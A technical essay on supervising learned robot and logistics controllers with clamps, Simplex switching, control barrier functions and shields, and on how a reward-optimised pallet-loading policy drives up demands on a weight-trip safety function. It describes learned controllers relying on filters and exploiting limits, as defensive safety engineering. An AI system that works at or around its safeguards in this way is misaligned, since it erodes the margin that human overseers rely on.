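S is the smallest permitted distance between the curtain and the hazard, K is the speed of approach (1.6 m/s for a walking person), T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. The robot needs about 1.1 s to stop in the worst case, of which the curtain takes 11 ms and the mechanical stop takes up to a second. K × T is therefore 1.76 m. The robot may also be moving towards the curtain, which adds to the distance. The pallet truck takes 0.95 s to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 1.52 m in that time. The two need to be at least 2.38 m apart when the scanner detects the person.

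This caution can make a robot much slower. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional speed limiter that always assumes a person is approaching at 1.6 m/s. With their settings, an arm one metre from a person may move towards them at no more than about 0.56 m/s, and it must stop at a distance of 0.49 m. In a simulation of just over four hours, the arm completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, averaging 15 per cent of its intended speed.

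### A clamp on the output

The simplest supervisor for a learned controller is a clamp. It compares each command with a maximum and passes on the smaller value. Its designer doesn't need to know how the learned controller works.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes this arrangement in clause 10.2.3 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition). A conventional function determines an acceptable range of outputs for each input and cuts off anything outside it. TR 5469 mentions the name "safety cage" for such designs and warns of two problems.

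Clamping the control strategy's output to a fixed limit does not usually suit machines with inertia. Whether the truck is in danger depends on its position and speed, and neither responds at once to a new command. A clamp at 1.5 m/s would let the truck still be moving at 1.5 m/s when it is 30 cm from a rack, although it needs 86 cm to stop.

The other problem appears when the designer lowers the limit until it is safe everywhere. If the truck had to be able to stop within 10 cm at any point on its route, it could go no faster than 0.35 m/s. If the learned controller commanded higher speeds, the truck would run at 0.35 m/s nearly all the time, which a one-line program could also achieve. ISO and IEC warn that simple limits can inhibit the learned component until its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself", which removes the reason for using machine learning.

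A clamp on speed works better if its limit depends on the distance to obstacles. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a clamp, built for a small rover that a neural network steered through a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The supervisor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in an outer zone and at 1 m/s in a middle zone. In the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The researchers chose the two speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. They then checked the zones by driving the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s.

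In normal use the network never commanded more than 1 m/s, so the speed caps had no effect. The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. The caps slowed the rover in both bends, and it finished the course without an emergency stop. However, the researchers had made the side zones small to avoid constant stops in a corridor two metres wide, and they justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depended on the learned controller keeping to that limit, which the simulated attack removed.

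### Switching to a trusted controller

Another approach, which control engineers call the *Simplex* design, is to switch to a simpler controller before the learned one makes the system unsafe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no safety guarantees, a high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe but performs less well, and a decision module that switches between them.

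The truck's trusted controller can simply apply the brakes. Ten times a second, the decision module checks whether the truck could still stop if the learned command ran for one more cycle. Suppose the truck is moving at 1.5 m/s and the learned controller can accelerate it by at most 1 m/s². After 0.1 s, the truck could have moved 0.155 m and reached 1.6 m/s, and it would need another 0.96 m to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the trusted controller when the gap falls below about 1.12 m. If it waited until the gap was 0.86 m, the stopping distance at the current speed, the next learned command could make a collision unavoidable. TR 5469 likewise requires that the safe state still be reachable, despite inertia, when the supervisor switches.

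Braking is a simple fallback, but some systems need active control to stay safe. For these, the designer has to work out which states the trusted controller can still recover from. Nesti and colleagues did this for a motorised arm that balances a pendulum upright. They calculated a region of recoverable positions and speeds, and an index that rises from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the edge of the region. The trusted controller took over from the neural network when the index reached 1 and handed control back only when it had fallen below 0.1. Without this gap, the system could switch rapidly between controllers near the edge.

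They also note that a strict guarantee requires predicting the next state, as in the truck calculation. They left this step out because computing time was limited and their region was a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

However, a more cautious region gives the learned controller less freedom, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If the truck's designer always assumes a wet floor, the switching distance in the example rises from 1.12 m to 1.76 m. Jäger and colleagues instead calculate the region during operation to suit the current context, and choose among several trusted controllers. Their mobile robot stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

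### Control barrier functions

Full braking is often more than the situation requires. A supervisor that uses a *control barrier function* changes the learned command only as much as necessary. Such a supervisor is one kind of *safety filter*, which checks each action of a learned controller and replaces or corrects any that would lead out of the safe region.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The supervisor accepts a command only if h does not fall too fast:

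dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses, and −γ × h is the simplest form of a more general condition. It allows h to fall quickly far from the edge but not to fall at all at the edge. Even if h always falls as fast as permitted, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

In every control cycle the filter then solves a small optimisation problem. Let u_L be the learned command and u the command that the machine receives:

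Minimise ½ (u − u_L)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

For machines with several motors, the square becomes a sum of squares. When the command has a linear effect on the machine's motion, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in a few milliseconds.

#### One dimension by hand

The truck is driving straight towards a rack. Let x be the gap and u the acceleration, which is negative when the truck brakes. The safe region has to include the braking distance:

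h = x − 0.4 − v²/(2a)

The 0.4 m consists of the reserve of 0.1 m and a rough allowance of 0.3 m for the reaction time. The gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so:

dh/dt = −v − v × u/a

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives the highest permitted acceleration:

u ≤ a × (γ × h/v − 1)

The optimisation now has an obvious answer. If the learned command satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value, which is the bound itself. With γ at 2 per second, a truck at 1.5 m/s whose learned controller wants to hold its speed (u_L = 0) gets these commands:

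| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 m | 0.94 | +0.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.30 m | 0.34 | −1.1 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² |
| 0.96 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

In one dimension, the barrier function is a clamp whose limit depends on speed and position. It starts braking gently at a distance and brakes fully only at the edge of the safe region.

The function h must include the braking distance. If h were just the gap minus 0.4 m, dh/dt would be −v, and the command would not appear in the condition, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives a general construction for such cases but warns that it may fail if the available command is limited, as braking always is. For the truck, the formula above avoids this problem because it never requires more than 2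 m/s² of braking while h is positive or zero. Finding an h with this property is much harder for an arm with six joints.

#### If the machine leaves the safe region

TR 5469 recommends barrier functions for machines with inertia because they can keep the system in a safe region for a limited set of worst-case commands. It says these regions are typically conservative because the method does not steer the system back towards safer states. It therefore suggests using the barrier to trigger a switch to a conventional stabilising controller, which amounts to a Simplex design.

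Ames and colleagues are more optimistic about recovery. When h is negative, their condition requires it to rise, so a machine that a disturbance has pushed out of the safe region should return. But this works only if the machine can brake hard enough. If the truck is 10 cm past the edge and moving at 1.5 m/s, the condition requires braking at 2.27 m/s², but the truck can brake at only 2 m/s². For a machine that may need its full braking force, switching to a fixed emergency stop is better.

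Barrier functions can still save a lot of time. In the simulation by Parma and colleagues, two controllers with a barrier function completed 994 and 789 laps, compared with 41 for the conventional limiter. Both used the person's measured acceleration instead of assuming a constant approach speed. The faster controller often dodged sideways and reached only 63 per cent of its programmed points, while the other, which had to stay close to its path, reached 93 per cent. The arm followed a programmed path in every case, so these figures do not show how a learned controller copes with corrections.

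### Tests with learned controllers

A learned controller may perform poorly when a filter corrects its actions, because the corrections put the machine into situations that never appeared in training. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this on a robot arm that had learned three tasks from 50 demonstrations each: sorting blocks while a person took some away, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. They used a printed face for the measured feeding runs.

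Their filter keeps the arm on the path that the learned controller chose and changes only its speed. It repeatedly calculates the space the arm could occupy if it continued briefly and then stopped, and the space the person could reach in the same time. If the two do not overlap, or any contact would be gentle enough for the task, the arm continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed this check. On the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with this filter and in 43 per cent with a barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions the controller had not learned to recover from.

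In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a barrier filter to a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into movements. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and keeps them away from an ellipsoid around an object the robot should not touch. A camera tracks the object as it moves.

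| Test | Violations without and with the filter | Tasks completed without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm near people, average of all tasks | Unsafe 56% of the time; 0% | 79%; 80% |
| Simulated arm with moving objects | Collisions in 66% of runs; 27% | 63%; 61% |
| Physical arm with moving objects | Contact in 11 of 16 runs; 3 of 16 | 13 of 16; 11 of 16 |

The first two rows suggest that a filter need not reduce performance much. The physical test in the last row is too small to confirm or refute this. The safety figures differ far more, partly because the researchers counted different things. In Agarwal's simulation, moving the object by just over a millimetre counted as a collision. When only runs in which the robot touched the object were counted, the rate fell from 54 to 13 per cent.

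Römer and colleagues saw no violation in 120 filtered runs, but that result alone is still compatible with a violation in about one run in 40. Their calculation is stronger evidence because it covers any command the learned controller produces, as long as the calculation's assumptions hold. Training with the filter active can also help. In *FAITH* (2026), a controller trained this way scored better than one trained without the filter.

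### What the guarantees assume

#### The model

A filter predicts how the machine will respond to a command, and the designer has to allow for errors in this prediction. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a fixed allowance on several trained controllers. The allowance covered between 0.3 and 95 per cent of the errors, depending on the controller. The learned controller determines which situations the machine gets into, so an allowance that was large enough before retraining may be too small afterwards.

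The filter also protects only what its model includes. In the same work, a simulated drone never violated the limits built into the filter, but it broke other limits in 12.6 per cent of time steps. Agarwal left the elbow and upper arm unprotected and approximated how the other parts would move. In one set of tests, the simulated arm caused collisions in 18 per cent of runs even when the filter was given the object's exact shape and movement.

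#### The sensors

The calculation by Römer and colleagues assumes that position measurements have a known maximum error, that people stay within a set speed and acceleration, and that the arm follows its planned path within a known tolerance. The guarantee does not cover a person whom the sensors miss entirely. Agarwal's filter relies on a vision model to identify the object to avoid. In six of 624 simulated runs, the model identified the wrong object, and the filter guarded that one instead. This can happen even when the filter's calculations are correct.

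#### The available braking

Parma and colleagues write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but in their tests on a real arm, the barrier function h sometimes became negative when a person moved quickly towards it, because the arm could not reverse fast enough. They suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the speed gained by using the barrier function.

When no permitted command exists, the optimisation has no solution, so the designer must choose a fallback. Parma and colleagues apply maximum braking. Agarwal's program carries out the learned command unchanged and records the event, which removes the protection when the filter cannot find a safe command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

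### How far this is from a certified safety function

For a conventional emergency stop, an engineer can add up the failure rates of the parts. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which the emergency-stop button accounts for 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, the safety controller with its input and output modules for 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and two contactors for 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is low enough for PL e.

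None of the filters tested on these arms comes with such a figure. They run on ordinary computers, and most rely on ordinary cameras. The optimisation program used by Parma and colleagues missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about seven times an hour, and the arm then repeats its previous command. A repeated command is usually harmless, but PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so someone would have to show that repeating the command is harmless almost every time.

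Some filters are learned. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes one for camera-based controllers. A learned filter helps when nobody can write down the safe region as a formula, but it puts machine learning back into the protective function, which makes that function harder to assess.

The fallback can be as hard to certify as the filter. A truck or a fixed arm can reach its safe state by losing power, but a walking robot would fall over. Its safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires its balancing controller to keep working. Ding and colleagues could assess the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but not the robot's reaction to the stop signal. They also left the robot's built-in obstacle stop out of the safety calculation because nobody had established its Performance Level, diagnostic coverage or independence.

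For the pallet truck, the practical solution is to use both kinds of protection. A certified scanner, independent speed sensors and a safety controller can enforce the protective field, because looking up a distance for a measured speed is simple enough to specify and test. A barrier filter can run on the truck's ordinary computer and slow the truck before anything enters the field. If the filter failed, the truck would make more emergency stops, but the field would still protect people as long as the scanner and brakes worked.

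## Why an optimised strategy works close to its limits

The risk calculation for the pallet cell allowed for nine overweight pallets a year. Whether the strategy stays within that figure depends largely on what its developers reward during training. If they give higher rewards for fuller pallets, training pushes the strategy towards planning pallets as heavy as the planning cap permits. A few unexpectedly heavy cartons are then enough to trip the scale.

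### How a loading strategy learns

Loading a pallet is a version of the *three-dimensional bin packing problem*, the problem of fitting boxes into a space with as little of it as possible left empty. In the *online* version, boxes arrive one at a time, and the strategy has to place each one while knowing at most the next few. Many researchers now use *reinforcement learning* for this. A program tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

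In *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference* (2025), the program receives a three-dimensional grid of the pallet, which records the density and rigidity of the contents of each cell, along with the dimensions, density and rigidity of every box waiting in a buffer. The objective is to fill as much of the available space as possible while keeping the stack stable. A stack counts as unstable if any box has moved or tilted by more than a set amount since the robot put it down.

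Other systems differ mainly in what they reward and how they search. *Preference-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Space-Time Efficient Online 3D Bin Packing* (Sarawgi, Manyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes the robot's time in the reward, because picking a different item or turning one round can improve the fit but takes longer. The system cut operating time by 44 per cent without packing less densely. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning Based Online 3D Bin Packing Spatial Strategy Optimization* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates placements with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. It packed more items on average than earlier learned methods.

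Limits on how the boxes may be stacked cost space. *One4Many-StablePacker* (2025) gives figures for a test with seven types of item:

| Limits in force | Share of space filled |
|---|---|
| None | 84.24% |
| Every item needs enough support from below | 83.36% |
| No item may carry more than it can bear | 82.49% |
| Both | 80.80% |

Without the load limit, the program put heavy items on top of lighter ones. The fullest arrangement was therefore one that broke the limits.

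Neither limit covers the total weight of the load, so the developers of the pallet cell would have to add one that does. They could reduce the reward for plans above 950 kg, or forbid any placement that takes the plan above that weight. A ban is stricter, and the strategy can follow it without exception. But the ban applies to the weights in the product database, whereas the scale weighs the actual cartons.

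### Why the best plan lies on the limit

A limit is *binding* if removing it would allow a better result. Suppose the weight limit is 950 kg, the strategy has planned a 900 kg pallet, and there is room for a 14 kg carton that is waiting. Adding the carton would fill more space and keep the pallet under the limit, so the 900 kg plan was not the best one. The same applies to each further carton until either the space or the permitted weight runs out. If the weight runs out first, the weight limit is binding and the best plan weighs 950 kg or slightly less.

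A pallet of light goods may run out of space before it reaches the weight cap, but a strategy that packs better can reach the cap more often. Suppose a pallet has room for two cubic metres of cartons and the goods weigh 600 kg per cubic metre. If the strategy fills 70 per cent of the space, the pallet weighs 865 kg including the wood. At 80 per cent it would weigh 985 kg, which is over the cap, so the strategy has to stop before then. Although the reward counts only volume, better packing has brought these pallets up to the weight limit.

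### From a weight error to a demand

The planning cap of 950 kg is 30 kg below the trip point. Assume the scale reading differs from the planned weight by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 kg. Variation in carton weight alone could produce this much error. If a pallet holds 64 cartons and each varies independently around its listed weight with a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, the total has a standard deviation of √64 × 1.5 = 12 kg.

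A pallet planned at the cap trips the scale if its error reaches 30 kg, or 2.5 standard deviations:

Chance of a trip = 1 − Φ(30/12) = 1 − Φ(2.5) = 0.62 per cent

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity stays below z standard deviations. Pallets planned well below the cap hardly contribute, so the number of demands depends on how many pallets the strategy plans at 950 kg:

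| Share of pallets planned at the cap | Pallets at the cap per year | Demands per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 90 | about 0.5 |
| 1 in 125 | 1,440 | about 9 |
| Every pallet | 180,000 | about 1,100 |

All three rows have the same cap, trip point, scale and accuracy of carton weights. The weight function operates in low demand mode in the first row, but has to act about every five hours in the last.

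The strategy can also raise the demand rate without planning more heavy pallets. A simple program that stops at the first carton that would exceed the 950 kg cap leaves up to 14 kg unused. If its heavy pallets are spread evenly between 936 and 950 kg, they trip the scale 0.17 per cent of the time on average. A strategy that can choose among several waiting cartons can get much closer to 950 kg, where the chance of a trip is 0.62 per cent. With 1,440 heavy pallets a year, the simple program would cause between two and three demands, and a strategy that loads close to 950 kg would cause nine.

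Lowering the cap has a large effect:

| Planned weight of every pallet | Chance of a trip per pallet | Demands per year |
|---|---|---|
| 950 kg | 0.62% | about 1,100 |
| 940 kg | 0.043% | 77 |
| 933 kg | 0.0045% | 8 |
| 925 kg | 0.0002% | 0.4 |

If every pallet were loaded to the cap, the developers would need a cap of about 925 kg to stay at 0.5 demands a year. Moving the same goods would then take about 4,900 more pallets a year than with a 950 kg cap.

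#### The tail of the distribution

The figure of 925 kg relies on the normal distribution being accurate 4.6 standard deviations from its centre. The sum of many small, independent errors is close to normally distributed near the centre, but the approximation can be poor far from it. Cartons from one production batch also tend to be too heavy together, so their errors are not independent.

Suppose one pallet in 1,000 holds 40 cartons from a batch that weighs 1.5 kg more per carton than the database lists. These pallets are on average 60 kg heavier than planned. The overall standard deviation rises only from 12 to 12.15 kg, which nobody would notice. But if every pallet is planned at 925 kg, demands rise from 0.4 to about 120 a year. At 950 kg, they rise only from about 1,100 to 1,300. A wider margin removes most of the demands caused by ordinary variation, so those that remain come almost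 entirely from unusual pallets.

Outliers of this kind also appear in measurements. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the predicted and actual movements of a small drone. The mean error plus three standard deviations was 0.052, but the largest error was 0.127, almost two and a half times as large. There were so many outliers that the researchers used 0.052 as their allowance.

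Optimisation can also shift the average error away from zero. If the database lists a 14 kg carton at 12 kg, that product fills a lot of space for its recorded weight. A strategy limited by the weight cap will therefore tend to choose it, and its heaviest plans will contain more underestimated cartons than a random selection would. If this makes pallets at the cap 6 kg heavier than planned on average, the chance of a trip rises to 2.3 per cent, and the number of demands rises from nine a year to 33.

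For moving machines, *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* draws a similar conclusion from the mathematics of its filter. A controller that seldom comes near a limit can stay safe even if the allowance for prediction errors is often too small, but one that operates at the limit needs a large enough allowance at almost every step.

### How often learned controllers trigger a filter

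The packing studies measure space, items and time, but not how often a scale trips. The closest measurements are counts of how often a safety filter corrects the learned controller in simulated drones and cars.

The idea that a learned controller has no reason to avoid such corrections is old. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to reward a controller after a safety filter, or *shield*, has replaced one of its actions. If an unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the replacement action, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy, because they carry no penalty. If each unsafe proposal is punished, the controller learns to avoid them, but is not guaranteed to do so every time. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases. Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a related "safety layer" in 2018, which changes an unsafe action to the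 nearest safe one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that this method accounts for only one step ahead, and it did not learn their drone task successfully.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) explains why training with such a filter can go wrong. If a filter limits a truck to 1.5 m/s, proposals of 2, 3 and 5 m/s all produce the same movement and the same reward, so the data doesn't show that 2 m/s is closer to the limit than 5 m/s. The paper calls this *action aliasing*. In its drone example, the controller got stuck on an unsafe action, although a safe one would have produced a higher reward. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

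#### With and without a penalty

The most systematic comparison is in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022). They trained controllers to hold a simulated drone in position with the filter active throughout, then measured the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. PPO, SAC and TD3 are common learning algorithms. The discrete version of PPO chooses from a fixed list of actions.

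| Algorithm | What the filter does with an unsafe action | Steps corrected, no penalty | Steps corrected, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | Uses a fallback controller | 41% | 1% |
| PPO, discrete | Changes it to the nearest safe action | 46% | 2% |
| PPO, continuous | Changes it to the nearest safe action | 47% | 44% |
| SAC | Uses a fallback controller | 17% | 4% |
| SAC | Changes it to the nearest safe action | 52% | 49% |
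| TD3 | Changes it to the nearest safe action | 26% | 26% |

No filtered controller broke a limit, so all of them were equally safe as long as the filter worked. The penalty nearly eliminated corrections in some cases and made no difference in others. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, hardly any corrections remained with or without the penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues noticed that changing an action only as far as the nearest safe one often leaves the machine at the edge of the safe region. It then has little room for its next action, so another correction may soon follow. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that takes later corrections into account when choosing each one. In a collision-avoidance task with 100 starting positions, this filter cut the total departure from the original commands by about half. The number of interventions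 therefore depends on the filter as well as on the learned controller.

The conflict between performance and interventions is easiest to see in a simulated car that had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, trained a controller without a shield and added one afterwards. When the shield had to intervene, several safe actions were often available, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them:

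| Choice among the safe actions | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Fewest interventions | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.4 (−15%) |
| Lowest cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.4 (+29%) |

Here a low cost means close following, so optimising for it kept the car nearer the point at which the shield had to act. Brorholt and colleagues also trained a controller with the shield in place, choosing only from safe actions, and its cost was far lower, at 6,912. It never proposed an unsafe action, so the shield never had to intervene. The ban on plans above 950 kg resembles this second design, but the scale still trips because of errors in the carton weights.

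#### Do controllers come to rely on the filter?

They often do. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a simulated drone fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so that following the path perfectly would have meant breaking the limit. They trained controllers with and without the filter and varied the penalty for corrections. The score measures how closely the drone followed the path, with 250 as the maximum:

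| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The controller that scored highest with the filter on was almost useless without it. A penalty ten times larger lowered the score by only three points and produced a controller that could follow the path by itself, though it still broke the limits without the filter. Developers who choose the version with the highest score would therefore choose the one that depends heavily on the filter.

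In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), controllers trained without a shield performed better and broke fewer rules than shield-trained ones when both ran without a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise describes controllers as "overly reliant" on a shield when it is suddenly switched off, and proposes phasing it out during training.

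#### Where the results conflict

Researchers disagree about whether a penalty for overrides is necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach, provided the same filter stays on in operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains competing robots this way without a penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a car learning to drift needed fewer corrections as training went on. But in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, four of ten training runs stalled completely because of action aliasing, until the researchers added a penalty.

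These findings are compatible because the proof concerns the best policy that training could find, and a particular algorithm may get stuck before finding it. The proof also concerns performance with the filter on, and a controller can perform perfectly while constantly triggering the filter. For the pallet cell, a strategy could therefore be optimal for production and still exceed the assumed demand rate.

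Penalties can also lead to less efficient strategies. In one of the simple grid worlds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, every version with a penalty settled on a longer route than necessary. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks a penalty might fail altogether, for example because the controller learns an unintended way to earn its reward.

The percentages do not apply directly to a pallet cell, where nine demands a year means one demand per 20,000 pallets. A correction rate that Krasowski and colleagues round to zero could be almost 0.5 per cent, which would mean nearly 900 demands a year if it applied to pallets. The experiments are better evidence that the rate depends on the reward, the algorithm and the filter than evidence for any particular rate.

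### What a penalty would do in the pallet cell

A penalty for trips can work only if trips occur during training. If the simulation uses the listed carton weights, no plan exceeds 950 kg, the simulated scale never trips, and the strategy learns nothing about the risk. The simulation therefore needs realistic weight errors, including the rare heavy batches.

The form of the penalty also matters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalise the square of the correction, so large corrections are penalised heavily and very small ones hardly at all. A 981 kg pallet and a 1,050 kg pallet each count as one demand on the weight function, so a fixed penalty for each trip would be more suitable.

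Its size is harder to choose. Suppose the developers set it to the production time that a trip costs. If clearing a trip takes eight minutes, the cell loses the time it needs for four pallets. Each extra kilogram on a pallet saves about 1/950 of a pallet. With a planned weight w that the strategy can choose freely, and z = (980 − w)/12, the best plan is the one at which the next kilogram gains as much as it costs in additional trips:

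1/950 = 4 × φ(z)/12

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The solution is z = 3.11, or a planned weight of 943 kg. If every pallet is heavy enough to reach that weight, the cell has about 170 demands a year, which is the best possible result for production. To bring the rate down to nine a year, the penalty would have to be far larger than the lost time.

By the same equation, if a convenient workstation cuts the clearing time to two minutes, the best planned weight rises to 948 kg and the number of demands to about 770. Making trips easy to clear reduces the temptation to raise the trip point, but it also reduces the output lost to each trip, so a strategy that weighs trips against output accepts more of them.

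### When the goods or the strategy change

The demand rate can change even when nobody changes the strategy. In a hot summer, a warehouse that sells more bottled water may build one pallet in 25 at the cap instead of one in 125, which raises the rate from nine demands a year to an annual rate of 45. If suppliers switch to stronger cardboard that adds 200 g to each carton, a pallet with 64 cartons becomes about 13 kg heavier. Until someone updates the database, the chance that a pallet at the cap causes a trip rises from 0.6 to 7.6 per cent, and the demand rate rises from nine a year to about 110. Both changes affect only the goods, so a test of the software would not reveal them.

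Retraining can have similar effects even when the goods stay the same. Developers usually retrain a strategy to fill pallets better, so more pallets reach the cap and each gets closer to 950 kg. Changes unrelated to the reward can also have an effect. In the drone benchmark, replacing TD3 with SAC raised the share of corrected steps from 26 to 52 per cent under the same filter and without a penalty.

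Retraining may also put the error figures out of date, as it may a safety filter's allowance. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* found that the more a new controller's actions differed from those of the controller that had supplied the data, the less often the allowance was large enough. The rank correlation was −0.90 on one drone task and −0.80 on another, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Recalculating the allowance from a new controller's own data made it large enough again, but it had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13.

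In the pallet cell, the standard deviation of 12 kg likewise comes from pallets that the current strategy has built. A retrained strategy may combine different cartons, put more of one product on the same pallet, or use more of the products whose listed weights are too low. Its weight errors would then need to be measured again, even if the cartons, the database and the planning cap have not changed.

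## Ways to cap how often the strategy calls on a limit

Mattiuzzo and colleagues require that the loading strategy "cannot" exceed the demand rate in the risk assessment. Taken literally, this requires something outside the strategy to limit the rate even if training goes badly wrong. The designer of the pallet cell can assume the worst possible rate, check the weight while the robot builds the pallet, widen the margin below the trip point, or take the strategy out of service after too many trips.

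### Assuming that every pallet is overweight

The cell finishes 30 pallets an hour, so no strategy, retrained or not, can send more than 180,000 overweight pallets a year to the scale. The maximum is lower while the scale works, because each trip stops the cell. If clearing a trip takes eight minutes, a cell that trips on every pallet needs ten minutes per pallet instead of two and causes only 36,000 demands a year. But a failed scale does not stop the cell, so the designer should use 180,000 as the maximum.

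At this rate, the weight function operates in high demand mode, where the demand rate does not affect the required level. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, states this explicitly (IEC, 2003). The cell's two-scale design therefore still meets PL d.

The extra cost is in the hardware. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function must tolerate one hardware fault in high demand mode but need not tolerate any in low demand mode. A plant with a single channel would therefore have to buy a second. The pallet cell already has two channels, but the calculation must now assume that its contactors switch 180,000 times a year. At that rate, contactors with a B10D of two million operations would have an MTTFD of 111 years, which leaves the PFH estimate unchanged, but they would need replacing after 11 years.

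However, using PFH assumes that somebody notices a failure after the first missed pallet. If faults stay hidden until a yearly proof test, the earlier calculation for two channels gives a PFDavg of about 0.00033, or 60 missed pallets a year at 180,000 demands. The failures behind this average are very rare, but each could fill the racks with overweight pallets. Sending a test load over both scales every day would reduce the average to about 0.14 missed pallets a year. Assuming that every pallet is a demand makes the claim about the strategy true, but all the protection must then come from the scales.

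Process engineers have a milder form of the same idea. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* argues that nobody can validate an assumed demand rate before the plant runs, and that if the real rate is higher, hazardous events can occur at nearly ten times the tolerable frequency. The company recommends a minimum for the assumed rate, such as one demand every ten years. This prevents extremely optimistic assumptions, but a learned strategy could still cause demands many times more often than the assumed minimum.

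Aviation goes further with *run-time assurance*, a family of methods that includes the Simplex design and safety filters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes designs whose guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and do not regard the monitor as a substitute for that confidence.

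### A checker in front of the robot

A conventional program can add up the carton weights and reject any plan above the planning cap of 950 kg. If it takes the weights from the product database, it will approve all nine of the year's overweight pallets, because it makes the same errors as the strategy.

It therefore needs its own weight data, for example from a small scale on the infeed conveyor. Suppose this scale is accurate to 0.1 kg per carton, the pallet holds 64 cartons, and a damp wooden pallet can weigh 5 kg more than the assumed 25 kg. The scale for finished pallets can read up to 14 kg too high. In the worst case, a pallet that the checker has approved at 950 kg then shows:

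950 + 6.4 + 5 + 14 = 975.4 kg

This is below the trip point of 980 kg, so the pallet cannot trip a working scale. The designer could raise the cap to 954 kg. The calculation uses maximum errors instead of a normal distribution, so it holds even for an unusual batch of cartons.

The checker should add each carton's weight to the total as the robot takes it, since the robot may not follow the plan exactly. It should also block the next carton if the total would exceed the cap. A carton that an operator adds by hand after a jam would still go uncounted, unless the rules require reweighing the pallet.

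#### How much credit does a checker deserve?

The process industry addresses this question with *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). Analysts estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent protective layer fails. If a strategy without a checker would send 90 overweight pallets a year and the checker missed one in ten, nine a year would reach the scale.

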